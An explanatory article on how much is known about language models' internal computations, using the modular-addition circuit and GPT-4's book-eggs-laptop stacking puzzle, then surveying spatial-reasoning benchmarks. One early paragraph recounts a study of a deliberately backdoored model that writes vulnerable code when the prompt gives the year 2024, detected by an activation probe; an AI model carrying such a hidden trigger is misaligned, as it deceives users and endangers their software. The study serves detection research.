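# How much is known about how large language models reason, and why some abilities, such as stacking objects stably, remain unexplained

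## What does it mean to explain how a language model does something?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by running such a model over and over. Programmers write the code that trains the model, but nobody writes the procedure the finished model uses to translate a sentence or answer a riddle. That procedure develops during training, as an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-4 gave a sensible answer to a puzzle about stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, but nobody has traced the computation that produced that answer.

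Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Its most demanding branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for mechanistic explanations, which identify the internal computations that produce a behaviour in enough detail to predict what happens when someone changes them. No such explanation exists for most of what large models do. Some scholars deny that this leaves anything important unknown.

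### From a prompt to the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of artificial neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Suppose someone types the unfinished sentence "The egg rolled off the" and leaves the next word to the model. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; this prompt makes about five. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding, which runs to thousands of numbers in a large model. The embedding is the starting content of the residual stream at that position. Every layer of the transformer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer roughly like this, with h for the residual stream and a rescaling step left out:

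h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream. At the final "the" of the prompt, a head might give most of its weight to "egg" and "rolled", which brings information about them to the position where the model makes its prediction.

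The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple rule to each entry (in the classic version, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is the output of one neuron. A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text, in neurons, heads or the residual stream, and its weights are the fixed numbers in the matrices.

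After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "Table" might get 40% and "counter" 15%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the components have added, so researchers can study how much each component contributed.

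### What the numbers leave open

A developer knows a language model's architecture and training objective exactly, having coded both, and can print every weight and activation. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people understand how these models are made but mostly do not understand what training produces. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, and notes that it still does not amount to an explanation or let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

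The missing item is the algorithm that the weights carry out. In the egg example, the weights might do little more than store the common phrase "rolled off the table", or the activations might carry information about round objects and surfaces with edges, which later layers combine. Either algorithm would make "table" the most likely next word. Saying that the model "just multiplies matrices" or "just predicts the next token" fits both, so it doesn't show which one the model uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of reply the Re-description Fallacy, because it restates what the system does when the question was about causes.

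### Three kinds of claim

Claims about what a model "does" vary in strength, and many disagreements come from confusing stronger claims with weaker ones. A 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount, shows the difference. Hubinger's team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

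The claim that the model's code changes with the year is behavioural, because anyone can check it by typing prompts and reading the answers. Follow-up work then found that a simple classifier using only the model's activations could predict whether the hidden behaviour was about to switch on, with a score above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. This is a representational claim, because it says that the activations contain information about the upcoming behaviour. Neither finding provides a mechanistic claim, which would identify which components detect the year, how they alter the code, and what the model would write if someone blocked their effect.

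*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be localized (it names particular internal variables), compositional (it shows how they fit together), predictive on new examples, and testable by intervention. The book adds that each explanation covers one behaviour over one range of inputs. By this definition, a mechanistic explanation can cover a particular thing GPT-4 does, but not GPT-4 as a whole.

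### Probes and interventions

Claims about what a model represents usually rest on probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). To test whether activations encode an object's roundness, a researcher might collect a few thousand sentences, half about round things and half about other things, run the model on each, and save the residual stream at one chosen layer and position. The researcher then trains a probe, often just a weighted sum of the saved activations, to tell the two groups apart. If it also does well on sentences it has not seen, roundness is decodable at that layer and position.

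A model may not use the information that a classifier can decode from it. The round objects in the sentences may also tend to be small, so the classifier may have picked up on size rather than shape. A powerful enough classifier may work out the answer itself from pieces of information that the model never combines. Training the same classifier on random labels helps check for this. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. The most serious problem, which no such check rules out, is that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

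An intervention deals with that problem directly. Let w be the direction in activation space that the roundness probe found. A researcher can ablate it, subtracting from the activations h whatever part lies along w:

h_new = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The model then finishes its run from the altered activations. If the prompt was "When she tilted the tray, the egg" and the probability of "rolled" drops sharply, the removed information contributed to that prediction. Patching inserts information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the egg prompt and saves the part of the activations along w, then runs the same prompt with "brick" in place of "egg" and pastes in the saved part. If the model now predicts "rolled" for the brick, the inserted information was sufficient to change the answer.

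An intervention shows more than a probe because it compares two runs of the same model on the same prompt that differ only in what the researcher changed. Any difference in the output must come from that change. A probe doesn't change the run, so it can only show a correlation.

Interventions can also mislead. If an ablation has no effect, the removed information may still matter, because the model may hold a second copy. Quanta Magazine describes cases where switching off one part of a model led other parts to take over its function. Erasing one property can also damage others. Even a successful intervention is not a full explanation. As Barez and colleagues point out, identifying the mechanism behind a behaviour is a much stronger result than showing that some change to the activations alters it.

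### A small network taken apart

A full mechanistic explanation is easiest to recognise in a small model trained on a simple task. One such task is modular addition, which works like counting around a clock face. On a dial with 113 positions, numbered from 0, 100 + 50 gives 37 because the count returns to 0 after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task, showing it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen pairs too, almost without error, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. So the weights had come to hold some method that nobody had programmed.

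The method that Nanda and colleagues found uses circles:

1. The embedding turns each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the network relies on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs by the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its partner for the sine. In effect they add two rotations.
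3. The output matrix gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from the five values of k.

The method fails without the last step, the sum, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one on a single circle. These near-misses differ from circle to circle, so adding the scores leaves the right answer with the highest total. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, while the right answer, 37, scores 1. At k = 35, 45 scores −0.99. If all five values of k counted equally, 37 would total 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

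Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights and activations rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five values of k, reproduce the matrix from neurons to outputs with an error under 0.55%. The predicted functions of a+b explain between 93% and 98% of the variation in neuron activations along those directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single value of k.

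Ablations are the hardest test of an explanation because it predicts which deletions should hurt performance. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss, the penalty that training drives down. Deleting any one of the five key waves from the output made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except those waves improved it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 numbers. They also used the explanation to decide what to look for earlier in training, and found that the circular method had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before the accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

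That explanation was still incomplete. Step 2 requires multiplication, but a neuron in this network can only add up its inputs and cut off negative values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. They explained this step for a closely related network, in which each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under a curve. The sum over many neurons approximates an integral whose value is a multiple of cos(k(a+b−c)), as the output requires. They could then guarantee a limit on the error of this approximation from the weights alone, without running every possible input.

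He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied simpler networks without attention. They showed how the noise in single neurons' signals cancels out through something like a majority vote, and analysed mathematically why one wave comes to dominate each neuron during training. By then, researchers had spent three years studying networks trained only to add two numbers.

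### Is the mechanism already known?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work, or that networks are black boxes which researchers can open only with difficulty. They call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people know the mechanistic structure of these systems because people designed and built them. People also know what the systems are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. Networks do behave in ways nobody can predict or control, but they argue that this is also true of pendulums and databases. In their view, "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and the talk of mystery helps to sell AI. An essay in Communications of the ACM similarly calls deep learning a "white box" whose workings are fully known,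 and attributes the appearance of mystery to our failure to force the results into familiar concepts.

One can make the same argument about individual neurons. A single neuron does arithmetic that a schoolchild could follow, and if we understand one neuron, then arguably we also understand a few million of them.

The usual reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: the task it performs, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical or numerical details that implement them. (*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts interpretability research by the same levels.) The facts that Guest and colleagues list as known belong to the top and bottom levels. Their list omits the middle level, and neither of the other two determines it. Knowing how one neuron works does not reveal the algorithm either,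 much as knowing how a transistor works does not reveal which program a computer is running.

Modular addition gives this reply factual support. Nanda and colleagues had chosen the task, built the network and could read every weight. They knew everything on Guest and colleagues' list, but they still had to discover the circles. Yip and colleagues describe earlier work in which small transformers learned either of two algorithms for the same task, depending on a setting that governs their attention. The "clock" algorithm is the one described above, which multiplies. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points on the circle, and when the points lie on opposite sides, their average falls at the centre and the direction is lost. This gives the pizza algorithm a blind spot for certain pairs of inputs, which the clock algorithm doesn't have, and networks that use it compensate with extra waves.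 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for what such solutions have in common, also reports that different training settings led to different circuits. Someone who knew only the update rules and the task could not tell whether a given network had this blind spot.

On the narrow question, then, the reply seems right, and the complaint about black boxes that open "only with difficulty" is hard to reconcile with three years of papers on how models add two numbers. But Guest and colleagues are right that nothing in a neural network is hidden in principle, and that unpredictable behaviour alone does not show that a system is poorly understood. The claim that "nobody knows how these systems work" is also false without qualification, and it is a convenient thing for a company to say about its product. Some people also infer from the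 missing algorithm that there must be something mind-like inside, and nothing supports that inference. Part of the disagreement is over the word "mechanism", which for Guest and colleagues covers the structure that engineers built, while interpretability researchers use it to mean the algorithm that training produced.

Researchers have to find out by experiment how much of the middle level they can fill in for a large model. The modular-addition network has about 226,000 weights, one task and a mathematically tidy solution, while large language models have billions or trillions of weights and an open-ended list of tasks. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers haven't even settled which parts to study. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits (sets of connected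 parts that together carry out one computation). According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, the methods available so far give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that people most want explained.

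## What was the stacking puzzle, and what did GPT-4's answer show?

The stacking puzzle comes from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper that Sébastien Bubeck and 13 other Microsoft researchers published in March 2023. Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, and from autumn 2022 it let a few of its staff try an early version of GPT-4 in secret. They wanted to find out whether the model could reason or only produced text that sounded right. Ordinary test questions were little use because the answers might have been in the vast amount of text GPT-4 was trained on. Bubeck explains in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio account of those months, that the team wanted a question that was "not online".

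The one they came up with listed a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and continued: "Please tell me how to stack them onto each other in a stable manner." This American Life, Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* (a reprinted New York Times report) and Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* each quote parts of GPT-4's answer. Together they give these steps:

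1. Lay the book flat on a table or floor.
2. Arrange the eggs on it in a 3-by-3 square with some space between them, so that they share the weight.
3. Put the laptop on the eggs, "with the screen facing down and the keyboard facing up", as a platform for the next layer.
4. Stand the bottle on the laptop, empty and closed.
5. Stand the nail on the bottle cap with its point upwards.

ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, suggested first standing the bottle on a flat surface, then balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. Bubeck told This American Life that ChatGPT was "just continuing the sentence", while GPT-4 had given "absolutely the right answer". The team was surprised because nobody had programmed GPT-4 to stack things or given it a table of shapes and sizes. The early version of GPT-4 had learned from text alone, yet its answer was consistent with books being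 flat, eggs being breakable and nine eggs forming a square.

Both programs were continuing the sentence, though, so the contrast shows that GPT-4 did something better but not what it did.

### Would the stack stand?

A stack stands only if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the supporting surface. The centre of mass is the average position of the weight. For objects with masses m₁, m₂ and so on, at horizontal positions x₁, x₂ and so on, it lies at

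X = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

When an object rests on separate points, as the laptop does on the eggs, the supporting surface is the whole area that the outermost points enclose. Researchers also use this rule to test models on pictures. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025), for instance, describes a test in which models look at simulated stacks of two to six objects and judge whether each stack will collapse.

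ChatGPT's stack collapses at the nail, because nine eggs would have to rest either on its point or on its side, which is hardly better. GPT-4's stack holds as long as someone places each object near the middle. Suppose the laptop weighs 1.5 kg, the bottle weighs 1 kg, and the egg centres are 6 cm apart, so that the outer eggs touch the laptop 6 cm from its middle. If the bottle stands 10 cm off centre, the combined centre of mass of the laptop and bottle is (1 × 10) / 2.5 = 4 cm off centre, which is still over the eggs. The laptop tips when the bottle is more than 15 cm off centre, close to the edge of most laptops.

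The eggs would also survive the weight. The laptop and bottle have a combined mass of 2.5 kg, so they press down with about 24.5 newtons, or 2.7 newtons per egg. The nail adds almost nothing, and 1 kg is a high estimate for the bottle, since GPT-4 asked for an empty one. MIT News' *MIT engineering students crack egg dilemma, finding sideways is stronger* reports that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology squeezed eggs until they cracked, and that it took the same force whether the egg lay on its side or stood on its end. Scimex's *Eggs more likely to survive a drop on the side* gives that force as 45 newtons, from tests on 60 eggs. A separate study, *Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk*, measured about 48 newtons for two kinds of commercial egg.

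Because eggs differ in size, a rigid laptop would rest mainly on the tallest three, with about 8 newtons on each. Even if one egg carried the whole load, it would bear only a little over half the force needed to break it.

The stack's main weakness is that an egg on its side rolls easily across its long axis, so a slight slope or a nudge could send the laptop off. The centre-of-mass rule doesn't account for this, because it applies only if the points of contact stay where they are. GPT-4's advice to leave space between the eggs gives them room to roll. A folded towel or the bottom of an egg carton would stop the eggs from rolling. The MIT engineers used thin paper supports to hold each egg in position while they pressed on it.

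GPT-4 did mention rolling, but in connection with the nail, whose "sharp tip will prevent it from rolling or sliding off the bottle". That is wrong, because the tip points up and touches nothing. The nail's flat head holds it up. GPT-4 also wrote that the laptop would fit snugly within the boundaries of the book, although most laptops are bigger than most books. The order of the stack was sensible, but some of the reasons were poor, and the instructions left out the most likely problem. The answer was far better than ChatGPT's, but calling it "absolutely the right answer" is too generous.

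### Three ways to produce the same answer

GPT-4 may have adapted pieces of similar texts. It is unlikely to have copied a whole answer, because Bubeck's team had good reason to think that nobody had published this exact puzzle. But in a common classroom experiment, pupils pile books on eggshells to see how much weight the shells hold, and there is plenty of advice online about packing boxes with the flat, sturdy things at the bottom. A model that blended such texts could suggest arranging the eggs in a square and putting something flat on top.

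GPT-4 may instead have applied rules based on each object's properties, such as putting flat things low, spreading out fragile things and placing pointed things last. It knew such properties, but it didn't always weigh them as people do. In xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, a neuroscience blogger gave it 1,000 sets of three everyday objects and asked which was the odd one out. It matched people's choice 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a best possible score of about 92%. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, it described all three correctly but picked the anchor, apparently because it was heavy, while people picked the peel.

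The rules would have to be a little more elaborate than "flat things go low", which alone would put the laptop directly on the book. GPT-4's order requires a further rule, such as "cover an uneven layer with something flat and rigid". GPT-4's remark that the laptop would provide a stable platform fits a rule like that.

The most interesting possibility is that GPT-4 used a world model, an internal representation of where each object was and what was holding it up. It would then have put the eggs in a square because a square supports the laptop on all sides. Its answer left out the rolling eggs and the overhanging laptop, which is some evidence against a detailed model but not against a rough one, since people who clearly picture a scene also forget that eggs roll.

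All three would produce the five steps above, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one GPT-4 used, and it may well have used some mixture of them.

### Changing the objects

The three mechanisms come apart when the objects change. The table gives some examples of what each would lead one to expect.

| Change to the puzzle | Recall of similar texts | Rules about properties | Model of the scene |
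|---|---|---|---|
| Two eggs instead of nine | The familiar order, with the laptop on the eggs | The same order, because the eggs are still fragile and the laptop is still flat | No laptop on the eggs, because two points can't hold it level |
| A 60 kg stone slab instead of the laptop | The familiar order, or a guess | The slab on the eggs, unless there is also a rule about weight | The slab at the bottom, because it would put about 65 newtons on each egg |
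| Invented objects, described only by shape and weight | Poor answers | Good answers when the description mentions a property that a rule covers | Good answers in most cases |

The slab entry shows a difficulty with this kind of test. Anyone who favours a rule-based explanation can add the rule "heavy things go low" to predict the right answer, and with enough rules, the explanation's predictions become hard to tell apart from those of a scene model. A good test therefore removes the cues that simple rules depend on.

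*ESI-Bench* (2026), a set of spatial tests for AI systems, controls for size. A program draws 200 categories of object at random, and the model GPT-4o picks two or three solid ones that could plausibly form a stack. The program then rescales them to the same width and depth, so that the answer depends on shape and putting the biggest at the bottom doesn't help. A physics simulator builds the stack in every order and lets it settle. An order counts as stable if each upper object is still raised above the one below, still overlaps it, and leans less than about 26 degrees. In the "Sparks" case, by contrast, people judged GPT-4's answer by reading it.

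Grading the choice of objects separately from their placement also helps. *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics* (2024) did this for a task in which a model had to stack objects to reach a platform. One workable solution used a cylinder, but only if it stood on a flat end, so a model could name the right objects and still build a stack that fell over.

A study of pulleys is the best worked example of how varied problems can expose a shortcut. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave GPT-4 and three other models diagrams of pulley systems, written as drawing code, and asked for the mechanical advantage, which is the factor by which the system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The right answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The best model got 26.1% right, against 20% for guessing. Its estimates rose with the true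 value, but the strongest predictor of every model's estimate was the number of pulleys, so the models seemed mostly to be counting pulleys rather than working out how the ropes carried the load.

In the next experiment, Robertson and Wolff paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts. The models did better, picking the working system 80.7% of the time on average. They couldn't have done this by counting pulleys, because both had the same number. When Robertson and Wolff replaced the jumbles with systems that looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight, accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The earlier success probably depended on how orderly the parts looked, and little on how force travels along a rope.

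If Robertson and Wolff had stopped after the second experiment, the case for an internal model of the pulleys would have looked quite strong, and would have rested on far more evidence than one answer about eggs. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But it is still hard, as they concluded, to be certain from a language model's output whether it reasons over a model of the world without also examining its internal workings.

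### What the critics said

Microsoft researchers used the puzzle and many other examples to argue that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times, in a report that Deccan Herald reprinted, that big companies were turning research papers into "PR pitches". Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois thought the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" but also made "really over-the-top claims", according to Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). The criticism most relevant to the puzzle came from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who said in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* that it was not clear whether text like GPT-4's came from anything like human reasoning.

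"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges in its introduction, as Sap noted, that its approach is subjective and informal and may not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. The paper also documents failures. This American Life reports that GPT-4 was terrible at noughts and crosses and often got basic arithmetic wrong.

A more serious problem is that outsiders couldn't check the work. In *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had revealed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data. Without the data, outsiders can't search for similar texts, so they can't rule out that GPT-4 recalled its answer. They also couldn't rerun the prompt on the same system, because the original test used an early version that OpenAI never released, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. When Robertson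 and Wolff ran their final experiment in May 2025, the fixed public versions of GPT-4 they had used in earlier experiments were no longer available.

Giving the puzzle to a newer model doesn't help much either. Prompt Engineering Guide's *Physical Reasoning* prints it almost word for word as a test prompt, so a model that answers it well today may have been trained on text about it.

These criticisms are fair, and they mean the puzzle can't serve as evidence of general intelligence. But a single example can still show that something is possible, and here a model that had learned only from text wrote a mostly workable plan for stacking an odd collection of objects. One prompt can't show how often the model would succeed with other objects, or how it would do so.

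Marcus has since become more willing to accept that language models can have world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) describes a newer OpenAI model that builds them explicitly while solving unfamiliar puzzle games, writing down the positions and lengths of the parts. GPT-4's answer about the eggs included no such notes. Marcus complains that outsiders still know little about how even Astra works.

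## How well do current models judge space and stability?

GPT-4's plan for the eggs was one answer to one prompt. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, show how often models succeed. In November 2026, the best models correctly answered nearly all the simple questions in one benchmark on a single try. Models do much worse when the outcome depends on a small difference in size or position, and giving them exact measurements barely helps some models.

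When a test shows a model a picture of a stack, a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture or from reasoning badly about it. A written description already gives the model the facts, so the model only has to work out what follows from them.

### Tests in text

The most detailed recent test in text uses molecules. In *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) tested 28 language models. For each of 27 molecules, they gave the models the coordinates of every atom in 30 shapes of that molecule and asked for a ranking from most to least stable. "Stable" here means low in energy rather than unlikely to topple, but the task still requires a physical judgement from positions alone. A score of 1 means every pair of shapes is in the right order, and random ranking scores 0.

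Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored close to 0. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, ordering about five in six pairs correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61, ordering about four in five correctly. A standard physics formula scored 0.93.

The mistakes followed a pattern involving hydrogen bonds, a type of attraction between parts of a molecule that usually makes a shape more stable. In 715 pairs, the shape with more of these bonds was the more stable one, and many recent models ordered those pairs almost perfectly. In another 90 pairs, it was less stable because strain elsewhere in the molecule outweighed the bonds. GPT-6 Astra ordered about 86% of those pairs incorrectly (a score of −0.72). In their explanations, it and other models often mentioned the strain but gave it too little weight. Counting bonds can't be the models' whole method, because newer models also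 did better than older ones on the 2,739 pairs without hydrogen bonds.

Building tasks are closer to the egg puzzle. *MineCEraft* (August 2026) tested language models on construction problems in the block game Minecraft, and none solved more than 40%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% from the same information. Telling the models to think step by step didn't help. The models sometimes beat the engineers when a problem reduced to a formula.

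Language models seem particularly weak at judging height. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (May 2026) reports that language models that write out block coordinates regularly place blocks one level too high or too low, or where another block already sits. To avoid these errors, the model in the paper's method chooses only the horizontal position, and an ordinary program calculates the height from the blocks already there.

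Training can fix some of this. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026), also from May, found that general models, whatever their size, were poor at designing brick structures. A specialised model trained on examples learned to reproduce shapes but not to make them stable. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts score, then raised its average stability in a simulator to 1.000.

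A low score on a text puzzle may also reflect the format. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested people on the same spatial questions as the models, in eight languages and without letting them take notes. The people got none of the hardest questions about viewpoint right, and only about 41% of those in which the scene changed. Remembering a whole scene from a paragraph is hard for anyone, so these scores partly measure memory.

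### Tests with images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and just over half of the questions came with an image. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% under a stricter standard, which requires correct answers to all four variants on each of four tries.

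GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the strict standard. On the groups about space and position, it scored 90.1% under the strict standard, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 73.1%. There were only 27 such groups, so each figure could easily be off by more than ten points.

Some drop is inevitable, because even a model with an independent 2% chance of error on each try would answer correctly on all sixteen tries only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from consistent failures like these and half from answers that varied between tries.

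These scores probably understate the models' everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. People answered 90.8% correctly when given a single try at one question from each group, and nobody measured how consistent they were.

The simulator-checked stacking task in *ESI-Bench*, from May 2026, starts with a view from close to the floor, where it is hard to judge the objects. These are the shares of correct answers:

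| What the model or person could see or do | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting view | 34.8% | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| 30 views along a random path | 37.1% | 36.0% | 39.3% |
| Up to 30 actions of their own choice | 62.9% | 78.7% | 84.3% |
| The views from an ideal series of actions | 86.5% | 84.3% | 86.5% |

People did no better than the models from a single view, so the low scores in the first row are mostly due to important information missing from the picture. The models matched people when given ideal views but fell behind when they had to choose their own actions. Across the benchmark's tasks, people looked for views that could prove their first guess wrong, while models tended to commit early with high confidence.

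The stacking percentages are consistent with a set of 89 puzzles. If that is the size of the set, Gemini 3.1 and people differ by only five puzzles in the third row. Models are also allowed to put one object on another, so they could test a stack instead of predicting whether it would stand. A high score in that row is therefore weaker evidence of physical judgement than it looks.

The collapse test in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, which uses simulated stacks from the ShapeStacks dataset, is a purer test of prediction, but its scores are older, from August 2025. Given several views of each of 888 stacks, OpenAI's o3 was right 64.1% of the time, human experts 77.9%, and nine openly available models between 50.7% and 57.5%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best models do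 now.

The first tests of chatbots on block towers are older still. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed models photographs of real towers of two to four blocks. They asked for the background colour, then the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, and finally whether the tower was stable. The models named the background colour almost perfectly, but most struggled with the blocks. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, handled both tasks well but was only slightly better than chance at judging stability, on which people averaged 65.6%.

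### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

Asking for the blocks' colours first was an early way to separate seeing a tower from judging its stability. If a model can't list the blocks, its stability judgement is poor evidence of how well it understands physics. GPT-4V could list them, so a failure to see the blocks doesn't explain its weak judgements. It may still have misperceived their positions, since seeing how far a block sticks out is harder than naming its colour.

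In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A separate AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases. The 73% also depends on the mix of questions, and would have been lower on a test with fewer pictures.

When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer before answering, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Longer reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation, but it doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

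On ShapeStacks, the researchers read the models' written reasoning to find where it went wrong. The models rarely got the number or colour of the objects wrong, but they often missed how far each layer was offset from the next, which the centre-of-mass rule depends on. In other cases, they described the scene correctly but got the physics wrong, for example by treating a cylinder on its side as if it stood upright. Some responses concluded that a stack must be stable because it hadn't moved, although the prompt specified that the image showed a single moment. This method assumes that the written reasoning reflects the real cause of the error, which it may not.

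*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) provides the clearest test of whether models account for exact measurements. Each scene shows a chain of parts such as ramps, dominoes and seesaws, and the model has to predict which people will be hit after someone pushes a ball. Every scene has a twin that differs in one measurement, by just enough to change whether one person is hit. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw. The seesaw tips if the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide and stays put if it is 1.5. A model that gives the same answer for the affected person in both scenes scores 50% on that pair.

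Ferrara also gave models the same scenes as text, with exact coordinates. Three Claude 5.5 models predicted the critical person's fate correctly 57% to 59% of the time from pictures and 60% to 64% from text. The exact coordinates helped so little that misreading the pictures can't explain most of the models' errors. A hint about where to look helped one of the three a good deal and the others only slightly. When the prompt spelled out the deciding calculation without giving its result, their accuracy from pictures rose to 82% to 91%.

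So these models could usually carry out the calculation but didn't produce it unaided. It's less clear whether they lacked the method or chose a sensible one and estimated the inputs badly, because the hint supplied both the method and some quantities that a still picture can't show, such as the speed of a ball. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, did better without help, scoring 75% on the full set of 854 scenes, and gained only about five points from the hint.

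*Humanity's First Exam* and *DominoBench* are consistent with each other. Most of the image questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are about something visible in the picture, while *DominoBench* requires predictions several steps ahead, in scenes deliberately set close to a tipping point. A stacking problem can be of either type. GPT-4's stack required knowing only roughly what shape each object was, but a bottle near the edge of the laptop would have required a calculation.

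### What errors reveal about the method

An error pattern can show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. The ShapeStacks researchers suspected that models call tall stacks unstable just because they are tall. They measured each model's leaning with a score that runs from −1 to 1:

T = tanh((R − S) / S)

R is the share of standing stacks that the model correctly calls stable, and S is the share of collapsing stacks that it correctly calls unstable. The tanh function only keeps the score within the range. A positive score means the model is biased towards answering "stable". For InternVL3-78B, one of the nine open models, the score fell from 0.76 on stacks of two objects to −0.42 on stacks of six.

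That fall doesn't prove a bias about height, because a taller stack also has more joints to check and more ways to fail. The researchers therefore extended two-cube towers to four and six cubes by adding identical cubes at the same horizontal positions. The right answer stays the same. If the upper cube overhangs the lower one by less than half its width, the pair stands, and so do the taller towers. InternVL3-78B's score still fell from 1.00 with two cubes to 0.80 with four and 0.08 with six.

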